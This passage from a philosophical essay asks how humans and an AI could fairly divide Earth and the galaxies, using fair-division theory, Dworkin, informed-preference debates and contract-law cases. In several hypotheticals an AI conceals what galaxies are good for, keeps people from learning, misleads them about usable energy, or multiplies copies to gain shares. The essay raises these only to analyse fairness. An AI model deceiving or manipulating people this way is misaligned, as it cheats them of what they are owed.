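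*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) proposes a similar division. Humans would preserve Earth and some region around it for existing life, and convert the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. The preserved region could include the solar system or even the whole Milky Way and still leave almost everything else for conversion. Few people would feel the loss, since humans have sent only five probes on course to leave the solar system. The arrangement might also prevent a war over what to do with space. If the conversion went wrong and an AI filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would at least survive. Baum and Owe find the case strong but not definitive.

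Both proposals are about disagreements among humans, and they are much less appealing when the buyer is an AI. MacAskill thinks the best possible futures might be far better than a common-sense utopia, so people who settle for one may be giving up nearly everything of value. In a trade among humans, someone else at least uses the galaxies for something that may be very good. Baum and Owe likewise intend the rest of the cosmos to serve a moral purpose. If Ben is mistaken, selling to total utilitarians might do little harm to the world, but selling to an AI that wants the galaxies for paperclips would waste whatever good he had failed to see.

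Forethought warns that Nash bargaining would give different results now than later. Many people could now get most of what they want from a modest amount of wealth. Once they have it, their remaining wants may grow steadily with resources, and a few more comforts would no longer satisfy them. Reflection with the help of a very capable AI might have the same effect. The near-focused side would then become more like the far-focused side, which would leave less to gain from trade, so an AI that foresaw this would want to reach an agreement early.

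### Descendants who feel trapped

A participant in the discussion of Nardo's question observed that people don't pass on their values perfectly, so some descendants of people who sold the stars will want those stars and may feel trapped in an unfair deal they had no part in. Baum and Owe concede a related problem. An agreement is fair partly because people can refuse terms they object to, but most of the people this one affects don't exist yet, and the best anyone can do is appoint someone to represent them.

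How much this matters depends on how strongly the descendants might care, and a small chance that they will care enormously can matter more than an even chance that they will care somewhat. Suppose the near-focused side still values nearby resources at 100 and will later value distant resources at either 1 or 200. On average, the original deal is still better than an equal split unless the chance of 200 is close to one half or higher. If the higher value is 2,000 instead, a 5% chance of it is enough to cancel the gain.

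A defender of the trade can answer that every generation makes choices its descendants must live with, and that these descendants would inherit a very comfortable Earth. That answer is good enough for most inheritances, but people who dislike the country their grandparents chose can usually leave it. The participant suggested a similar option here, with people free to move between the zones if they followed the local rules, and some room reserved in the contract for Earth's children to start colonies. This would help descendants who wanted to live among the stars more than those who wanted to decide how the stars were used. Giving descendants that choice might require limits on what the present generation can sell.

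### Telling a mistake from a value

One way to find out what lies behind a low score is to see what would change it.

A fact may be enough, as it was for Ana. The person should hear what a galaxy's energy can do, how long Earth will last, and how safe Earth would be beside a far stronger neighbour. A seller who would change the score after learning these things is in the same position as the villagers.

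Some people may know all the facts but need help to grasp the size of the numbers. Suppose Carla gives the galaxies 5 points. She has read that there are 20 billion of them, but thinks of "a lot of galaxies" as one thing. Then someone asks her to compare how many people could live lives like hers in one inhabited galaxy and in a thousand, and she raises her score to 60. She already cared about how many people have good lives but had failed to apply this to the galaxies, so she changed her score without learning a new fact or acquiring a new aim. Her new score should count, and it would support a claim to a sixth of the galaxies.

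It is hard to tell whether Carla has understood something or has just reacted to the question. People who have to value several amounts may raise their offers only to look consistent. Carson responds by citing a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which the same people valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second more than the first, but the third hardly at all, because it would topple many of the lake's famous limestone towers. They were evidently paying attention to the details. A test for Carla could include a similar step, in which more galaxies would not further her aims, to see whether she noticed.

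Putting the amounts side by side does not always help either. Carson reports that people who value several amounts almost always respond to scale. But *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that separate groups offered significantly more for the larger of two sets of endangered species, while people who valued both sets did not. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence about anyone's preferences.

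Another test is whether someone treats numbers the same way closer to home. Suppose Ben thinks a disaster that kills a thousand people is far worse than one that kills a single person, but that a thousand inhabited galaxies matter about as much as one. He should be able to explain the difference. He might say that he owes a lot to people who exist and nothing to people whom nobody has created. Many thoughtful people believe that, and a better grasp of large numbers wouldn't change it. If he has no explanation and revises his score for the galaxies, his original score was a mistake by his own standards.

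Ben's indifference is a value if only a new aim would change his mind, such as coming to care about creating happy people. In that case, an AI that buys the galaxies from him hasn't tricked him, provided Earth is safe and he can live with what the AI does with the galaxies.

Most populations will contain all three kinds of people, and averaging their scores can hide the differences between them. Ana's 70, Ben's 5 and Carla's 60 average 45, below the 50 that humans need for any claim beyond Earth. An estimator who treated the three as one party would let the AI have every galaxy, although Ana and Carla would envy it.

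## Whether claims should follow actual or informed preferences

An AI that wants the galaxies will ask why Ana's 70 points should count against it when she only ever gave them 5. The case for counting the 70 goes like this:

1. A fair division measures each share by its worth to the party that receives it.
2. That worth depends on what a resource can do for the party, not on what the party believes it can do.
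3. People's beliefs about distant resources are false, or they have no beliefs about them at all.
4. So people's present valuations mismeasure their shares.

Someone could accept all of this argument and still hold Ana to her 5 points. The argument establishes that a measurement is wrong, but a further step is needed to show that anyone must act on the right one, and the best defences of actual preferences dispute that step. The premises need checking too. The first to check is that the size of a share is its worth to whoever gets it, because Ronald Dworkin, who brought the envy test into political philosophy, rejected that idea.

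### Dworkin's auction

In Dworkin's 1981 thought experiment, shipwreck survivors with little hope of early rescue reach an uninhabited island with plenty of resources. They agree that nobody has a prior right to anything there. They divide the resources in an auction, bidding with equal numbers of clamshells while an auctioneer adjusts the prices. Anyone can ask the auctioneer to break a lot into smaller ones and start again, and the sale ends only when nobody wants another round. Nobody then prefers another person's share to their own, so the result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test. *Dworkin’s Auction* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming, which could be equal shares if other people's bids made them cost the same.

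The auction also prevents a kind of unfairness that the envy test misses. Suppose the person dividing the island traded everything on it for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gave everybody the same amount of each. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, but a person who hated both could fairly complain about the choice of goods. Clayton (2000) notes in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* that, for this sort of reason, Dworkin treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for equality. People could make the same complaint about an AI that offered everything beyond the solar system as a single lot, because those who wanted ten nearby stars couldn't bid for them.

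In a passage that Reich quotes in a thesis on the theory, Dworkin writes that the true measure of the resources devoted to someone's life is how important those resources are to others. The size of the AI's share would then depend on what humans would have paid for it, not on what it was worth to the AI.

This gives the argument for informed preferences a new basis. The price of the galaxies should reflect what humans give up by going without them. If humans bid as though galaxies were nearly useless, the price is too low, and the AI seems to have taken much less from them than it has. On Dworkin's measure, one bidder's ignorance distorts the size of everyone's share, including their own.

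(The survivors are all human and accept one another as equals, and Dworkin doesn't discuss a bidder of another kind.)

### What bidders need to know

Dworkin wanted people to decide how to live with an accurate idea of what their choices cost others. It is less clear how well he expected them to understand the goods. Reich reads Dworkin as assuming that bidders already know about floods and other natural hazards that could affect what they buy, and thinks this assumption is unjustified. Arnsperger (1997), in *Reformulating Equality of Resources*, blames Dworkin's lack of precision for economists' misreadings of the theory, and argues that the envy test needs restating, starting with the nature of the preferences it uses. This choice matters even on the island. If a survivor spends half her clamshells on a dry well because she thinks it has water, her share passes the test when it uses her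 actual preferences but fails when it uses informed ones.

Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin failed to appreciate how idealized the conditions must be for the auction to work as he wanted. Heath also denies any conceptual connection between the auction and freedom from envy, and concludes that Dworkin's island example gives no reason to presume in favour of real markets. Economists modelling such markets commonly assume that each buyer is too small to affect prices. If humans and an AI are the only bidders, each side affects every price and could gain by pretending to want something less than it does. Saying that the bidders were free to bid is therefore a weak defence of a real bargain over galaxies, even setting aside what they knew.

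In a 1987 essay, later a chapter of *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin came closer to specifying what bidders need. His principle of authenticity requires that people have the chance to form and examine their convictions, attachments and plans before bidding. They must also have the chance to influence other people's, since what others want affects prices. Dworkin used the principle to defend freedom of conscience, speech and association. If the survivors had never been free to argue about how to live, their bids would reflect only the opinions others had given them.

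The principle counts against a settlement that people accept immediately, before most of them have had a reason to form a view about galaxies. But it requires only that they have an opportunity to learn and reflect, and they can still reach the wrong conclusion. If Ben has had plenty of time and good teachers and still gives the galaxies 5 points, his score is authentic, even if he ignored the teachers and believes that galaxies are small.

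The principle also does little when only the AI knows a relevant fact. People could have every freedom Dworkin lists, argue for a century, and still bid on the basis of false beliefs unless the AI told them the fact. And if the AI also had the right to influence other bidders, it might be a far better advocate than any human.

Dworkin goes further when he discusses disability. Nobody can buy another person's eyesight at an auction, so he asks how much insurance people would have bought against blindness if they had equal money and didn't know their own chances of going blind. He sets compensation at the average payout. Clayton points out that these imaginary buyers are well informed. Dworkin therefore bases compensation for disability on informed choices that nobody has made.

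The imaginary policy, like Ana's 70 points, is meant to work out an amount. Pomona College's notes give the natural objection that someone who never chose to buy a policy has exercised no option at all. That objection would be serious if the policy were meant to show that people had consented to something. Dworkin also admits that he would prefer to know what each disabled person would have bought, but he thinks using the average payout is better than nothing.

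### When preferences are evidence

Economists usually measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued that welfare can't consist in getting what one prefers, since people prefer some things because of false beliefs and others for someone else's sake. But they thought economists could keep using this measure if they treated preferences as evidence of welfare. In their view, what people prefer is a reliable sign of what is good for them when they are pursuing their own interests and are well informed enough to judge them.

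A shopper choosing between two loaves of bread usually meets these conditions. Someone choosing between Earth and a galaxy probably meets neither, because she doesn't know what could be done with a galaxy and most of what she might want from one is for other people. If so, her 5 points are not strong evidence of anything.

This supports the premise that a resource's worth depends on what it can do, but it doesn't support a large claim, because a mistaken score can be too high as easily as too low. Suppose Dan gives the galaxies 80 points because he thinks his great-grandchildren could live in one. By the earlier formula, he has a claim to three-eighths of them. Then he learns that the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so even a ship travelling close to the speed of light would take over two million years to reach it. He lowers his score to 40, and his claim to the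 galaxies disappears. Anyone who wants to correct Ana's score because worth depends on the facts has to accept the correction to Dan's too.

In *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare*, Arneson (1989) uses informed preferences to decide what people are owed, measuring welfare by "ideally considered" preferences. These are the preferences a person would have after calm and clear deliberation with all the relevant information. They are also "second-best", meaning the deliberation must allow for how much the actual person would resist its advice, what overcoming that resistance would take, and how likely anyone is to try. For example, a man who would love opera after a ten-year course, but will never take the course, isn't owed opera tickets.

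Arneson was writing about justice among people. When the division is between people and an AI, the qualification creates a problem, because the AI might influence whether people ever take the course. It could keep their claim small by preventing anyone from teaching them about galaxies. An estimate of how likely people are to learn should therefore leave out anything the other party controls.

### Bargains made in ignorance

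Courts have long had to decide whether someone who sold a thing without knowing its value can have it back.

In February 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Hector Organ learned that Britain and the United States had made peace. A British blockade had been keeping the price of tobacco down. Before the news became public, Organ bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm. The firm's agent asked if there was any news that might affect the price, and Organ seems not to have mentioned the peace. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent, and the firm took its tobacco back. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a buyer has no duty to share such outside news when both sides have equal access to it, but that neither side may do or say anything to mislead the other. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had misled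 the firm.

*Sherwood v. Walker* (1887) concerned a cow called Rose 2d of Aberlone. Hiram Walker agreed to sell her to a banker for about $80, her price as beef, because both men believed she couldn't breed. She turned out to be pregnant and worth at least $750, and the Michigan Supreme Court let Walker cancel the sale. The majority reasoned that a barren cow is substantially different from a breeding cow, so the men had never agreed on a sale of the cow Walker actually had. A dissenting judge thought the buyer had suspected she might breed, which would make the purchase an ordinary gamble.

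Ana is more like Walker than like Laidlaw. Walker was wrong about what the cow could do, whereas Laidlaw's firm knew what tobacco was for and was wrong only about what other people would soon pay for it. This difference seems to matter a great deal for claims. If humans learned how badly the AI wanted the galaxies, they could drive a harder bargain, but the galaxies would be no more useful to them. Learning that the galaxies could keep human minds running would change what the share was worth to them.

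The AI's lawyers could reply that Walker and his buyer made the same mistake, while people who accept Earth know that they don't understand galaxies. They could cite *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), in which Clarissa Wood sold a jeweller a pretty stone for a dollar. It turned out to be an uncut diamond worth about $700. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sale stand because neither party had known what the stone was and Wood had chosen to sell it without finding out.

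That case would help the AI only if the AI were ignorant too. A jeweller who recognised the diamond and called it glass would have committed fraud, but it is harder to judge one who recognised it and kept quiet. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave the best-known defence of silence in 1978. He argued that people would stop paying for surveys to find ore if the law made them give the results to the landowner before buying the land. People need no such incentive to acquire information they come across by chance.

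The incentive argument is weak for galaxies. The AI would presumably do the research anyway, because it would have to learn what a galaxy can do in order to use its own. If the research deserved a reward, humans could pay a fee, but it's hard to see why the fee should be nearly six billion galaxies, the two-sevenths share that Ana's informed score would give humans.

In all three cases, someone already owned the thing for sale. Nobody owns the galaxies, so a better comparison may be the law on dividing property, which is often stricter about disclosure. Divorcing couples in England must tell the court everything relevant. In *Livesey v. Jenkins* (1985), a man had agreed to give his former wife his half of their house. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, set the agreement aside because she hadn't revealed that she was engaged to someone else. An AI that negotiated a division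 while hiding what the galaxies were good for would fall short of this standard.

But courts usually respond to such cases by undoing the deal so that the parties can negotiate again, not by imposing the price an informed seller would have asked. Contract law therefore protects informed consent more than it enforces informed preferences. That is reasonable when the property can still be returned, but after an AI has used a galaxy for a thousand years, there may be nothing left to return.

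### In defence of the preferences people have

Ben knows what galaxies can be used for and says he is content with Earth, so it would be strange to insist that he is disadvantaged. Parr (2018), in *How to Identify Disadvantage*, describes the dominant approach as choosing a metric, then using it to judge whether one person's opportunities are less valuable than another's. The envy test instead relies on what people themselves would prefer.

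Clayton finds in Dworkin a "first person test", which lets people count as disadvantages only what they treat as disadvantages in their own lives. In Clayton's example, David and Michael both love football until Michael acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more. Michael's welfare falls, but he is delighted by the change and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. It would be odd to compensate him for something he regards as good luck. In *Mistakes and the continuity test*, Lazenby (2016) discusses a similar requirement that someone can't claim compensation from another person unless she believes she is worse off than that person.

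It seems right that Ben has no claim to any galaxies by this standard, but wrong that Ana has none until she learns what they can do. Dworkin's treatment of unwanted tastes suggests a way to distinguish the two cases. He considers a person who can't bear tap water, sees no good reason for the aversion and would rather be rid of it. He accepts that she could in principle be compensated for having to buy bottled water, because her aversion gets in the way of the life she wants instead of being part of it. Ana's ignorance is like this aversion, because nobody wants to keep a false belief about what a galaxy does.

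Some beliefs, such as religious ones, are harder to set aside. Clayton's *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (2002) discusses critics who think religious lives go worse because they rest on false beliefs. A government that agreed might compensate people with religious upbringings by offering them secular opportunities, or it might subsidise humanist societies. Dworkin's theory rules this out because it lets people rely on their own convictions, even inadequate ones, when resources are divided.

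A woman might give the galaxies no points because she believes that God gave people the Earth and kept the heavens for himself. As with Ana, her score depends on a belief about the world, and if the belief is false, correcting it might give her a claim. But whoever corrected it would be deciding whether her religion is true. A reasonable limit would be to correct only beliefs that people would themselves give up if they saw the evidence. She would probably accept an astronomer's figure for the distance to a galaxy without changing her belief about God.

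The woman who would never use a galaxy might still think that an AI with 20 billion of them had taken too much. Begon (2021) argues in *Disadvantage, Disagreement, and Disability* that disabled people should have a voice in whether they count as disadvantaged. For Begon, the convictions that matter are about whether people have what they are entitled to, not which pursuits are worthwhile.

### Trading on the preferences people have

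The economist Robert Sugden defends actual preferences without assuming they are wise or even consistent. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, and that economists should advise those people rather than a planner who decides for them.

Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, also criticised the idea that economists can find people's true preferences by removing their mistakes. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. He might take cake in a cafeteria that puts the cake at the front, and fruit in one that puts the fruit at the front. He makes no error of fact or logic, but feels more like having cake when he sees it first. If this is possible, removing someone's errors needn't leave a single set of preferences.

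SuperReasoner is a serious problem for an estimator who wants to find Ben's true score, but a smaller one for Ana's, because her correction rests on a fact. (One could also give up on preferences and use an objective standard, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed.)

Sugden's defence mainly concerns what people may do with what they have. His results about markets take each person's starting property as given, so they don't determine how to divide something that nobody owns. His view of opportunity may even favour a larger human share. He thinks it is good to be able to have something you don't want today, because you might want it tomorrow.

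Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, offer another reason to let people choose for themselves. Much of what people know about their own wants is tacit and emerges only when they face real goods at real prices. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, this information may not exist until people choose. Anyone trying to estimate what informed humans would bid for a galaxy might then have nothing to discover.

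Goldstein and Salib also expect trade to improve a bad initial division by moving resources to the people who value them most. They note that Rockefeller's early lead in oil did not last. But trade helps only when both sides gain, and in the earlier example of Earth and the galaxies, no such trade is possible once humans learn the truth. The AI would give at most a quarter of the galaxies for Earth, and informed humans would value that quarter at 17.5 points and Earth at 30. Trade would not change the original division, because it is already efficient by everyone's corrected valuations.

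Someone could still say that humans took a gamble and lost. Dworkin holds people responsible for the results of risks they could have foreseen and declined, but not for bad luck they couldn't avoid. He thinks insurance can turn unavoidable bad luck into a matter of choice, because anyone who could have bought cover and didn't has chosen to bear the risk.

Reich discusses an objection by Martin Sandbu, who imagines people who will have 10 units of resources if they stay healthy and 1 if they go blind. The only insurance on offer would change these amounts to 9.999 and 1.001. A blind person who turned down that policy hasn't chosen to be poor. For the same reason, if an AI offered people the right to reclaim one galaxy in a million and they declined, it couldn't treat the rest of their loss as a gamble they had chosen. They also couldn't have foreseen a use for galaxies that no human had thought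 of.

### People who speak for an ideal self

Relying on actual preferences also protects people from whoever would correct their preferences. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that anyone who claims to know what a person's real self wants can ignore or bully the actual person and call it freedom. An AI that wanted the galaxies would have a motive to do this. So would a human government, which could claim that its citizens' informed preferences required a vast building project across several galaxies, even if no citizen had asked for one. Actual preferences are easier to find out, because anyone can ask people what they want.

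Goldstein and Salib see a similar danger in asking a superintelligent AI to reflect on society's behalf. They think the arrangement is liberal only if the AI proposes its ideas and defends them in public like anyone else, rather than issuing conclusions that people must obey. But they suspect that such an AI might have little effect, because it could struggle to convince people. Clayton notes a related worry about Dworkin's own theory, which relies on judgments about what people would have chosen in other circumstances. These judgments are hard to make, and citizens might lose confidence that the results were just.

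These are good reasons not to impose an estimate on people who reject it. They are weaker reasons against a correction like Ana's, which she would accept as soon as she heard the fact. Respect for her consent is a poor reason for the AI to let her sign before she hears it.

### Who decides the size of a share, and who decides its use

Informed preferences could set the size of the human share, and people could then use that share according to their actual preferences, since a division only has to settle how much each side gets. Similarly, an executor dividing an estate counts a painting at its appraised value even if one heir thinks it is ugly, and whoever receives it can display it or store it.

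This would remove much of what Berlin feared. A mistaken estimate could still give people too much or too little, but it wouldn't let anyone run their lives for them. This approach also fits Dworkin's view, as Clayton presents it, that a project improves someone's life only if they identify with it. On this view, a child forced to take piano lessons can benefit from them if she later accepts their value, but not if she never does. Similarly, a trustee who used humanity's galaxies as informed humans would wish might fail to benefit actual humans, because they might never come to value that use. Leaving the decision to them would also give them time to come to value it.

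The size of a share and its use are hard to separate completely, because a thing's worth depends on what its owner does with it. Ana's 70 points for the galaxies depend on people using them to keep minds running. If there is only an even chance that people ever will, the galaxies are worth 35 to her against Earth's 30, and her claim to them falls from two-sevenths to one-fourteenth. The AI could argue for the smaller figure, since it would otherwise give up galaxies that might sit idle. Humans could answer that a farmer who leaves a field unplanted still owns it, and that they shouldn't have their claim discounted for uncertain use just because they decide slowly. The humans' answer seems better, at least if the galaxies would serve their present aims. If they wouldn't, as in Ben's case, the informed score is already low and there is no large share to defend.

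Selling a share is also a way of using it, and Sugden's principle would let people sell. But a larger share, like an equal one, would do them little good if they traded it away before they understood it. The contract cases suggest some conditions on sales, such as requiring the AI to tell sellers what it knows and to answer their questions truthfully. A waiting period would interfere slightly with actual preferences, but far less than a trustee would.

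Basing claims on informed preferences is harder to defend when information makes people's share smaller. Suppose everyone were like Dan, who gives the galaxies 80 of his 100 points before learning how far away they are and 40 afterwards. Humans would have a claim to Earth and three-eighths of the galaxies under their actual preferences, but only to Earth under their informed ones. Until they understood the distances, they would value Earth at only 20 points. They would have to give up galaxies they wanted because somebody else had calculated what they would want if they knew more.

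One could use actual preferences as a minimum, so that information could only increase a claim. But the AI could fairly object that it would lose whenever humans had underestimated and gain nothing when they had overestimated. It would be fairer to correct errors in both directions and require whichever side wanted a correction to demonstrate the fact behind it. Dan lowered his score when he understood the distance, so an AI that wanted his galaxies could start by showing him the measurements. Ana couldn't demonstrate the fact behind her correction if only the AI knew what the galaxies were good for, so the AI would have to disclose what it knew before either side's scores could count.

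## Measuring claims without preferences

If claims follow informed preferences, Ana's claim depends on a fact that the AI may be hiding, and if they follow extrapolated preferences, Ben's depends on how a thousand years of reflection would change him. Some philosophers, writing about justice among people, would measure claims without anyone's preferences, actual or idealized. Some of them start from what people need and others from means that almost everyone can use, and the two approaches lead to very different conclusions about claims to galaxies.

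### Needs and monuments

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes two kinds of standard for comparing what different people stand to gain or lose. A standard is subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards give badly wrong answers about whose claim is more urgent. Suppose a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Because he wants the monument more than the food, a subjective standard implies that anyone who owes him help with getting enough to eat owes him at least as much help with the monument, which few people would accept. Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, reads Scanlon as counting an interest as urgent if its effect on someone's wellbeing changes what support other people owe them.

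An AI that would give up everything else for more paperclips is in the same position as this man, and so is a human who longs to fill the galaxies with happy people. Wanting a galaxy badly doesn't mean that either of them needs one. The usual tests of fairness are partly consistent with this view, since they don't compare how intensely different parties want things. But they still give someone who puts 98 of 100 points on the galaxies a claim to almost half of them.

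Needs alone support only a small claim. Earth and perhaps a few nearby stars could provide food, medicine and enough energy to outlast the Sun, though people would also need protection from the AI. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Porter quotes, considers political systems that meet each person's most urgent needs before anyone else's next most urgent ones. That would work well in a famine, but once everyone has what they need, almost all of the 20 billion galaxies are left over, with no urgent needs to guide how they are divided. By this standard there is little wrong with the original settlement, in which humans keep a healthy, comfortable Earth. Humans would have a much larger claim only if staying alive for trillions of years counted as a need, and then the AI could claim the same need.

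Scanlon concedes that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, someone might say that people owe one another food because it is urgent, and that it is urgent because people owe it to one another. Humans can accept this circular reasoning because they mostly agree about food, but an AI that never eats has less reason to accept it.

### Means that suit almost any aim

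The political philosopher John Rawls measured shares by what he called primary goods, which are useful to people whatever they want from life. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, lists them as income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect.

Scanlon explains why someone might use such a list instead of measuring directly how well people's lives go. A good life depends largely on succeeding in worthwhile aims, so nobody can work out what would be good for a person without knowing their aims. But general principles have to cover people whose aims are still unknown. They can either require promoting whatever turns out to be good for each person or specify particular opportunities and kinds of help that everyone has reason to want. The second approach leads to something like primary goods. Scanlon thinks choosing between these approaches is already a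 moral decision. Two people with the same primary goods can have very different lives, because the list covers only what social institutions are responsible for providing.

This reasoning suits space well because hardly anyone has aims for a distant galaxy, and the people who might use one don't exist yet. Usable energy could take the place of income, since it can power farms, telescopes, human minds or paperclip factories. If humanity and the AI each get half of it, the human claim is the same whether people are like Ana or like Ben, and no estimator has to work out what they would want.

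As with splitting each good in half, people's share doesn't shrink because they fail to see what it could do for them. But equal energy needn't give the AI half of Earth. There are about 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, so humans could keep the whole solar system and let the AI have one extra star somewhere else. (Dworkin also divided resources, but he measured them by what other people would bid, which brings preferences back in.)

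*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) makes a similar argument against training AI to match people's combined preferences. People say they want accurate answers, but when they rate an AI's answers they tend to reward it for agreeing with them. Kazeev and Phan would hold every AI to a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to local values only above that floor. They compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods because achieving almost any set of goals requires them. Some critics think the floor merely reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be judged against something other than people's preferences. Accuracy, for instance, can be checked against the facts. Joules could be a similar benchmark for dividing energy.

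The comparison is less helpful on how much each party should get. One person can have an honest AI without depriving anyone else of one, but nobody else can use a star's fuel once an AI has burned it. If energy is useful for almost any aim, every party should have some, but it doesn't follow that they should have equal amounts. Equal shares require another argument, perhaps that nobody made the galaxies or owns them yet. Rawls allowed unequal income and wealth when the inequality benefited the worst off. By that rule, the AI could keep more than half if it used the extra to leave humans better off than an equal split would.

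### Adding up unlike things

If a share contains several kinds of resource, somebody has to decide how much each kind counts. Let x_k(S) be the amount of resource k in share S, and let w_k be its weight. The size of the share is

I(S) = Σ w_k x_k(S).

This has the same form as an additive valuation, with the weights in place of a party's points. Philosophers call the choice of weights for Rawls's list the index problem. It requires deciding how much income makes up for a lost liberty.

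Physics can supply some of the weights for space, but how much energy is usable depends on technology. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy, while fusing iron releases none. Matter falling into a black hole could release between about 6% and 42% of its mass, whatever it is made of. A ton of iron is worthless as fuel to someone who has only fusion, but as good as a ton of hydrogen to someone who can use a black hole. An AI with the better technology could let humans believe that only hydrogen matters, split the hydrogen equally with them, and keep everything else. So a measure based on usable energy doesn't fully protect people who don't know which technologies are possible.

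Time is harder, because physics doesn't determine how much a delay matters. Suppose one party gets 1,000 units of energy nearby and the other gets 1,500 units that it can't reach for billions of years. If late units count as much as early ones, the total is 2,500, and the party with the distant energy should hand over 250 units to make the shares equal. If a late unit counts for only a third as much, the distant energy is worth 500 and the total is 1,500, so the party with the nearby energy should hand over 250 units instead. The obvious way to choose between these weights is to ask how much the parties mind waiting.

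Some divisions are unequal by any plausible physical measure. The original settlement is one of them, because Earth has far less matter and energy than the rest of the reachable universe. People who still think the shares are equal are probably counting things they value, such as Earth's forests, its history, or the fact that they live there.

### What each side could do with its half

An equal split of energy can also be unfair, by the usual tests, to the AI that puts 20 points on Earth and 80 on the galaxies. If humans keep Earth and the two sides split the galaxies equally, humans like Ana get 65 points by their informed valuation. The AI gets 40 points by its own valuation and values the human share at 60, so it envies the humans.

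An equal split of every material might suit neither humans nor an AI. Humans need warm places with air, while an AI might prefer the cold, where computing can take less energy. They could trade, but humans could lose most of what the split was meant to protect if they traded too early.

Humans and AIs may not need the same primary goods. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman observe that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. They suggest that software piracy could amount to kidnapping for a digital mind. Protection from copying might therefore be one of a digital mind's most important primary goods, though humans have no use for it.

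Amartya Sen raised the related problem that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Someone who can't walk may need more money than others just to get around. Sen and Rawls both rejected utility as the measure of shares, as Robeyns recounts in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) argued for looking instead at what people are able to do and be.

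The difference between humans and digital minds could be much larger. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If one human and one digital mind split a fixed supply of energy equally, the digital mind lives 120 times as long. For both to live equally long, the human needs 120/121 of the energy, or about 99%. Maximizing their total years of life would give all the energy to the digital mind.

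### Minds that get more from less

That last rule measures a claim by the welfare that a party would gain from resources. Robert Nozick used it to argue against utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, so that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to them. Shulman and Bostrom think such minds could exist and use the more neutral term "super-beneficiaries". They describe nine ways in which a digital mind could get more welfare than a human from the same resources, including through low running costs.

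Claims could also be measured by pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer designing a mind could leave out that imbalance, along with boredom. If welfare means getting what one wants, an engineer could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already satisfied. If welfare consists of objective goods, a digital mind might still have more knowledge and more deep friendships than any human.

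Simple utilitarianism implies that people should then hand over everything to digital minds and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful. Many moral theories reject this, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that much milder principles also have troubling implications. If a government distributed a basic income according to how much each recipient would benefit, it might pay for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's.

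All this assumes that the AI has welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but an AI could also want galaxies without feeling anything. If welfare requires feeling, such an AI has no claim, even if it has excellent reasons for wanting the galaxies. Measuring claims by welfare could therefore give humans everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the AI is conscious, which people may be unable to determine when they have to divide the galaxies.

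Giving every mind an equal physical share would also reward an AI for making copies of itself. With 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, equal shares would leave humans about 0.1% of the total. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit how many babies these people had, so limits on digital copying need not be unfair discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who made voting copies of themselves might have to share one vote with those copies. If the same rule applied to galaxies, an AI would have to split its share with its copies.

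### A small share that might be enough

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives humans 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. Ordinary humans might find this almost as good as having everything, and someone who wants to maximize total welfare should find it about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It also protects against moral error, since nobody has to be sure whose interests matter more.

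In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. They also see a weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and a still weaker one for giving existing humanity a significant fraction, such as 10%. With 8 billion people, these minimum shares compare with an equal split as follows:

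| Human share | Galaxies for humanity | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth for each person | 160,000 | 2 million |
| 0.01% for humanity | 2 million | 25 million |
| 10% for humanity | 2 billion | 25 billion |
| Half for humanity, half for the AI | 10 billion | 125 billion |

Even the smallest of these shares would be unimaginable wealth by present standards, far exceeding anyone's urgent needs. Humans might find it hard to keep this wealth, because digital minds would outnumber them and think much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They think designing minds to consent in this way may be acceptable, partly because whoever builds a mind has to give it some preferences. They point out that people already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the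 British royal family.

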